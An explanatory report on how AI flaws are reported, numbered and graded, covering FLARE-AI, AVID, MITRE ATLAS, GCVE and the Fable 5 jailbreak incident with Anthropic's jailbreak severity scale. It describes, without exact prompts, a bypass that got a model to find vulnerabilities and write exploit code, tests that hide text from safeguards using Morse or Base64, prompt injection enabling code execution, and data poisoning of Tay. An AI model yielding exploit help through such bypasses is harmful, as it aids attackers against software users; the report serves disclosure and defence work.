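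Reporters must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The form hides questions that do not apply and produces a file that other software can read. Reporters can keep the file private or send it to recipients chosen from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, without filling in a separate form for each. When the service opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

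### Matching two reports of one flaw

Suppose two parents use FLARE-AI to report that the same chatbot gave wrong doses. If both give the model, version, access route and date, the developer can at least tell whether they used the same system. The access route matters because a model can behave very differently on its chat page and through its API. If both parents also describe how to reproduce the problem, the developer can try each parent's question on the version the other used.

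For a hosted chatbot, the most useful field may be the session identifier, which lets the developer find the original conversation in its logs. These may include settings and hidden instructions that the parents never saw. Outsiders cannot check the logs, so they depend on the reproduction steps and any evidence the parents attach. The paper lists no separate field for temperature or other sampling settings, so a reporter would have to think to include them.

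The session identifier, reproduction steps and evidence are optional. Security researchers had warned that a long list of compulsory questions would discourage people from reporting, and they were probably right. But a report with only the six required fields would rarely be enough to establish that two people had found the same flaw.

FLARE-AI treats failure rates in much the same way. Reporters use one word to describe how common a flaw is, and they may add statistics. The paper's example report rates its flaw "uncommon". A reporter could use that word for a chatbot that gives wrong doses in 2 percent of runs, and use it again after an update halved the rate. The 2025 proposal that the form grew out of recommended statistics for every flaw in a model's outputs, but on the form they are optional.

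The example report is only an illustration, but it also shows that even experts in AI reporting can leave the affected system unclear. It describes an attack that copied part of the weights of OpenAI models through the API. The system field gives "GPT-3.5-Turbo" with no date and lists ChatGPT, the API and a testing page as one product, but the measurements in the description come from two other models, ada and babbage.

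Longpre and colleagues consulted professional AI testers, who expected large numbers of reports that differed only slightly in their prompts. The testers suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording, but the researchers do not list this among the major changes they made. FLARE-AI could hardly detect duplicates alone, because it keeps no central store of reports to compare new ones with. Not having a central store protects sensitive details from theft, but it means each recipient has to find its own duplicates.

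Each report gets a long identifier. If a reporter sends one file to five organisations, all five can tell from the identifier that they hold the same report. Two people who report the same flaw separately get different identifiers, so the identifiers can't be used to match reports by flaw. The form can also fill in fields that a CNA would want, but the CNA would still have to decide whether to assign a CVE ID.

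### One chatbot in three registries

The registries that might receive these reports assign numbers to different things. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a good example for comparing them because it appears in three. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, users soon got it to post racist messages, and the company took it offline within a day.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each event a number and collects news reports about the event under it. Tay, for example, is Incident 6, and a reader can look up what happened and who was responsible. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also tracks events, along with hazards that have not yet caused harm. Duplicates are fairly easy to spot in such a registry because an event has a date, a place and usually some victims. But if the same chatbot flaw misleads two lawyers in different cities, those are two events, and a reader can't tell from their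 numbers that they have a common cause.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It has a numbered case study of Tay, AML.CS0009, and links it to numbered techniques such as AML.T0020, poisoning the data that a model learns from. A security team can use a technique's number to find similar attacks and ideas for preventing them. The number identifies what the attacker does, not the kind of weakness (as CWE does) or the affected product. Assigning a technique to an incident also implies a diagnosis, which may be wrong. Some of Tay's worst posts only repeated what users had told it to say, which is arguably not poisoning.

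The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US nonprofit, lists Tay as AVID-2022-V013. AVID tags its vulnerability records for security, ethics or performance, so a reader can find Tay alongside similar failures. AVID says that, unlike AIID, it records reproducible details down to specific models and datasets. Such details are hard to record for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew years before AVID existed.

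A company whose chatbot learns from its users could learn something from all three entries, but it could not use any of them to find out whether its chatbot has the same flaw. That was the first thing people could check about their software using the Log4Shell record.

The dose report would fare differently in each system:

| System | What gets a number | Numbers for the dose failure |
|---|---|---|
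| CVE Program | A vulnerability in a product | Probably none, unless an attacker can cause the wrong dose |
| AIID and the OECD monitor | An event | One for each case that becomes known |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | None, unless an attacker causes the wrong dose |
| AVID | A report or test result | Potentially one for every report or test |
| FLARE-AI | A submitted report | One for every submission |

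### Eighty-eight numbers for one model

AVID's original structure might have solved the problem of duplicates. One vulnerability number stood for a recurring failure, and several report numbers could point to it as evidence. AVID gives the example of AVID-2022-V001, gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, with two reports that measured the bias in different ways. The example seems to contain an error, because according to AVID's *Database*, the second report concerns another model, and the other test of bert-base-uncased has the next number.

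AVID has stopped issuing vulnerability numbers. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so AVID will file every new submission as a report. The relaunched database started with 277 new reports. AVID grades reports by the strength of their evidence, from an "issue", which rests on one or a few examples, to a "detection", which rests on a measured result that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test.

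Many of the new AVID numbers belong to flaws that already had a CVE number. For instance, AVID-2026-R0018 is a copy of CVE-2024-10954, a prompt injection in the program GPT Academic that lets an attacker run code. Such entries contradict the FLARE-AI paper's claim that the CVE Program has recorded only two flaws related to machine learning, one in Proofpoint's mail filter and one in LangChain.

Other AVID numbers come from Garak, a program that runs standard tests on language models. In February 2026, AVID filed 88 tests of a single model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, under 88 numbers. Fifteen of these tests used different codes, such as Morse or Base64, to hide text from the model's safeguards. Because AVID grouped these tests by input, each new code can add to the count. However, AVID's reports on jailbreaks often use one number for several companies' models.

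Some of the numbered records describe passed tests, not failures. AVID-2026-R0383 (AVID, 2026) reports that a Mistral model passed a test for misleading health information, based on one answer. A model that gave bad answers 95 percent of the time would still pass that test once in 20 attempts, on average. AVID gave a separate number to the same result for a Liquid AI model. A clinic searching for known problems with health advice could find both records and learn almost nothing from them.

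The larger tests are much more informative. AVID reports that the Liquid AI model passed 239 of 240 checks of whether it would recommend software packages that do not exist. This is a failure rate of about 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 2.3 percent. The CVE Records for AI products do not include a failure rate. The AVID record also names the model, its host and the test, so someone else could repeat the test and compare the results.

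Even a precise count depends on which detector scores the outputs. AVID-2026-R0603 (AVID, 2026) reports how the same model responded to false claims, using 150 outputs and four automatic detectors. The model's pass rate was 64.7, 51.3, 22.0 or 0.7 percent, depending on the detector. The detectors apply different criteria, so they need not agree, but the record does not specify which of them decides whether the model has a flaw. A developer could therefore cite a failure rate of 35 percent from the same record that a critic could use to cite 99 percent.

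### Numbering without one central definition

AVID stopped numbering vulnerabilities because nobody had settled what counts as one. GCVE, which republishes CVE Records, also has its own numbering scheme, which offers a way around this problem because each member organisation decides for itself what to include. These organisations, called GCVE Numbering Authorities, each have a number that appears in every identifier they issue. Existing CVE IDs use the number 0, so the GitLab flaw CVE-2024-3303 is also GCVE-0-2024-3303.

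Under such a scheme, one authority could assign identifiers only to jailbreaks that work in at least half of attempts. Another could assign them to broken promises in model cards, much as the proposed Common Flaws and Exposures would have done. Neither would need the other's agreement, and the identifier would show readers whose definition applied.

Having several numbering authorities can create duplicates. A hospital group, a university and a chatbot's developer might each assign a number to the same failure, such as the chatbot giving wrong doses, and someone would have to notice and link the records. MITRE's staff faced this problem with security tools in 1999. It would be worse for AI, because the authorities might also divide failures differently. If one authority has a single number for an assistant that leaks mail and another has three, one for each kind of hidden text that causes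 the leak, a simple table can't translate between them.

GCVE has published no rules for assigning identifiers to AI failures, but parts of its format could help. A guide from GCVE (2026) explains how to label vulnerability records that AI tools helped to write. One authority can publish such a label and another can supply part of its information, with the source shown for each part. If GCVE extended this to test results, a university could add its measured failure rate to the developer's record instead of issuing a second identifier.

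The guide also has fields for a model's name, version, provider and digest (a hash of its files). These currently identify the model that helped to write the record, but they would be just as useful for identifying a model that fails.

For now, GCVE seems better suited to experiments than to a permanent list. Several authorities could try competing definitions, and people could see which identifiers others cite. But a company that wants to know whether two warnings concern the same flaw needs the authorities to compare their cases, and nobody in a decentralised scheme is responsible for making them compare.

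### Whether better reports lead to fixes

A survey of reporting forms can show what information they collect, but not whether a complete report is more likely to get a flaw fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effects on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research. In their trials, security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. The team corrected the confusing terms and missing options that the trials revealed, but did not test what a developer would do with the reports.

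Research cited in the paper found that outside disclosure greatly sped up patches in ordinary software, which gives some reason for optimism. But that research looked at the effect of disclosing flaws, not at how many fields the report forms had. The developer of the dose chatbot may also receive a perfect report and still not know how to stop the wrong answers.

A good report may also fail to reach the people who use the model. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes pairing a database of AI vulnerabilities with an "AI bill of materials", a structured description of each model. If its suppliers kept these descriptions accurate, a hospital could use them to check whether it used the affected model, as it could with Log4j.

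Researchers could test FLARE-AI directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could take a set of confirmed flaws and randomly assign half to be reported to developers through FLARE-AI and half by ordinary email. Three months later, they could measure the failure rates again, using questions the developers had never seen. Counting closed reports would not be enough, because a developer can close a report by adding a warning to the model card, as Ai2 did for legal advice.

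## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the attempt to grade jailbreaks

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models, for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

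Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the report, the US government issued an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

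The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found were in ordinary software, and any new ones could get CVE IDs. But the weakness in Fable 5's own safeguards, which caused the shutdown, had no public identifier.

### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

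On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a few behaviours rather than a whole class of them. It added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The government took the report more seriously. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration as attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". By this account, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The US had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

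Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because a technique that gets Fable 5 to do an easy task might also get it to do a harder one. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it did not say which harder tasks it had tried or how many attempts the weaker models needed. A model that finds a vulnerability once in fifty runs can "identify the same vulnerability" as one that finds it every time, but it is much less useful to an attacker who does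 not already know the answer.

Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report routine defensive work. But its later list of what Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block, published in July, includes developing exploits. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is in a lower-risk category, which the safeguards block only some of the time. By that list, most of the outputs in the report were minor, but the exploit code seems to belong in the more serious category, even if any model could have written it.

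Many security researchers thought the order was an overreaction. AI Village, which had organised the DEF CON trial of flaw reports, helped draft an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reconsider. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate AI companies but argues that this approach did far more harm than good to cybersecurity.

### A fix that works more than 99 percent of the time

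Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Whoever wrote a public record of this jailbreak would have to decide whether blocking "over 99 percent" of attempts counts as a fix. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. If testers made 1,000 attempts and five got through, the measured block rate would be 99.5 percent, but the true rate could be as low as 98.8 percent. The figure also applies only to the reported technique. An attacker who knows that Anthropic has blocked it will try variations, and the block rate for those could be much lower.

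A user may still get the same answer after the fix. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. This makes sense if the aim is to keep Fable 5's extra abilities away from attackers. But a customer who read "fixed" in a record might assume that the product no longer helped anyone find those vulnerabilities.

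The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably benign. A company could reach a 100 percent block rate by blocking everything, so a record of the fix should also include the false alarm rate.

Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99 percent figure. Anthropic's announcement says only that the researchers found both sets of safeguards extraordinarily strong, which they could have concluded without measuring the block rate themselves.

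The name "Fable 5" would not be enough to identify the affected system, because Anthropic changed the classifier but kept the name. A record could instead list the service as affected from 9 to 12 June, describe the version that returned on 1 July as "mitigated", and give the block rate and test conditions. That description would be more useful than "fixed", and a second tester could check it.

### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

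Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it would not apply to the chatbot that gives wrong doses.

An assessor scores the technique on four axes:

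1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A technique that produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused, scores 4. If there is no gain, the score is 0, and the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
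3. **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores 0.

The assessor adds the scores and looks up the total in a table to get a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

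Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If each point triples it, for example, four points multiply the risk by 81, whether they come from one axis or four. But adding them also gives some very different jailbreaks the same total. A secret technique that gives expert-level help against a single target, after a lot of skilled work, could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, the same total as a technique that scores 1 on every axis.

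In such cases, Anthropic lets assessors raise the final level above the calculated one, but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbroken model has found a critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if no fix is available in the near term, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another. The rule makes it harder for a company to explain away a high score, but the company can still choose low scores for the individual axes.

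How often a jailbreak works affects its score only indirectly. One that works on the first or second try scores high for ease of weaponisation, while one that needs many retries scores low. The capability gain is lower if only some of the model's outputs are correct and an attacker needs expertise to tell which. The failure rate can't be worked out from the final level alone.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known it was. The government might have disputed that the gain was zero, but the scale would still have narrowed the disagreement to what attackers could already do with other tools, which the two sides could have tested.

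### How Log4Shell falls to zero

Anthropic's examples show how much a jailbreak's score depends on its date. In them, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j library. In December 2021, this would have been a serious jailbreak, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a severe rating requires the jailbreak to give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, or to save them a lot of skill, time or resources.

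Log4Shell itself still has a CVSS severity score of 10.0 out of 10, because the flaw is just as dangerous on an unpatched server. A CJS level describes what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's other options. Because those options keep improving, the level needs a date and preferably a list of the tools used for comparison. The rule against lowering a score can apply only within one assessment, since the Log4Shell jailbreak's score did drop to zero.

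The moving baseline could also let companies use each other's jailbreaks to excuse their own. Suppose three developers release models with similar hacking abilities, and all three can be jailbroken. If a competitor's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, each developer can say its own jailbreak adds nothing, although attackers would have much less help if all three fixed their safeguards. An assessor would need a rule on whether the baseline includes abilities that other companies are also trying to block.

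### A grade without a name

The CJS scale does not include an identifier for each jailbreak, a public registry or an organisation to assign numbers. Two researchers could submit the same technique and get different levels, and nobody else would know they had tested the same thing. Two unrelated techniques could also both be rated CJS-2. Keeping CVE IDs separate from CVSS scores let Apache raise the second Log4j flaw's score without changing its ID.

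At the start of the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was responsible for fixing the problem but had to infer which jailbreak the government meant. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that people had disclosed several potential jailbreaks to it and that it understood the government had received one of them. It said it had reviewed a report that "we believe is the basis" of the order. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

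Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have used a reserved number, as Apache did before Log4Shell became public, to confirm that they were discussing the same report without revealing the technique. They would still have needed to share the evidence, and the government might have issued the order anyway.

Designing a whole system around this case would be a mistake, because the model had unusual hacking abilities, national security officials were involved, and most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic. The case shows that even a government and a leading AI company can have trouble establishing which jailbreak they are arguing about, but not how often this happens or whether identifiers would help with more ordinary failures such as bad medical advice.

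### Companies that grade their own models

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers judge the severity of jailbreaks in their own products. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, and reports that companies listen to its findings but contest their severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

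Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers. A published rubric at least lets an outside expert see why a report got a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

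In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade reports, alert all affected companies at the same time, and give them a limited period to fix the problem before researchers could publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. To produce those statistics, its staff would need a rule for when two prompts count as one jailbreak. CNAs already face this counting problem with AI products, and the CJS scale does not help with it.

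Under CNAS's plan, two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity. Three of the plan's four criteria roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the result is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. This would be a useful addition, since an attacker can do more with a model that stays jailbroken for hours than with one that answers a single question.

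The security newsletter Resilient Cyber is more concerned that companies will misuse the scores. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to patch first, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach a particular system. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to patch by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA has replaced CVSS-based patching deadlines for US agencies with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

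A CJS level also doesn't account for where a model is deployed. The same technique is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic cannot know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the level themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so for CVSS. Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but thinks a rough common scale is better than none.

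### OWASP's broader scoring system

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common web application security risks, was already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. AIVSS covers many more problems than the CJS scale, including poisoned training data, manipulated models and agents that pursue the wrong goals. It focuses first on AI agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score and has a calculator, and its developers have added decision trees to help organisations choose a response.

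AIVSS would suit the email assistant that forwards private mail better than the CJS scale would, because the problem lies in what the assistant can do with its owner's account. The CJS scale is better suited to comparing ways of getting hacking help from a general model. Both are for grading problems, so two researchers couldn't use either to determine whether they had found the same one.

Resilient Cyber argues that OWASP would be the most natural place for a jailbreak scale, because people will doubt one that AI companies control. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS, so the recommendation is not neutral. Moving the scale to OWASP would not exclude the companies either, since Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the AIVSS founding members, as do US agencies such as NIST.

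### Developments since July

Ferreira (2026) has since reported, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (10 November), that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Wider adoption would make companies' grades easier to compare, but the Forum represents the companies whose models need grading, so it does not meet the demand for an independent assessor.

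Anthropic also opened a reporting program for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit reports to companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the program does not pay, but its terms are unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programs or have no such program.

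By early December, Anthropic did not appear to have published the program's results, such as how many reports it had accepted or what CJS levels it had given them, so there is no public evidence yet on whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak the same score. A simple test would be to have Anthropic, a competitor and an outside laboratory independently score the same 30 past reports, then compare the results.

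A complaint about Anthropic's response to jailbreak reports appeared on 5 December. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), from a Greek technology site, reports that in July a researcher and collaborators from CERT at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute described several ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher says a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails about it. This is one side's account, and "still works" could mean the jailbreak succeeds every time or once in 200 attempts. A company could describe the second case as blocking the jailbreak over 99 percent of the time.
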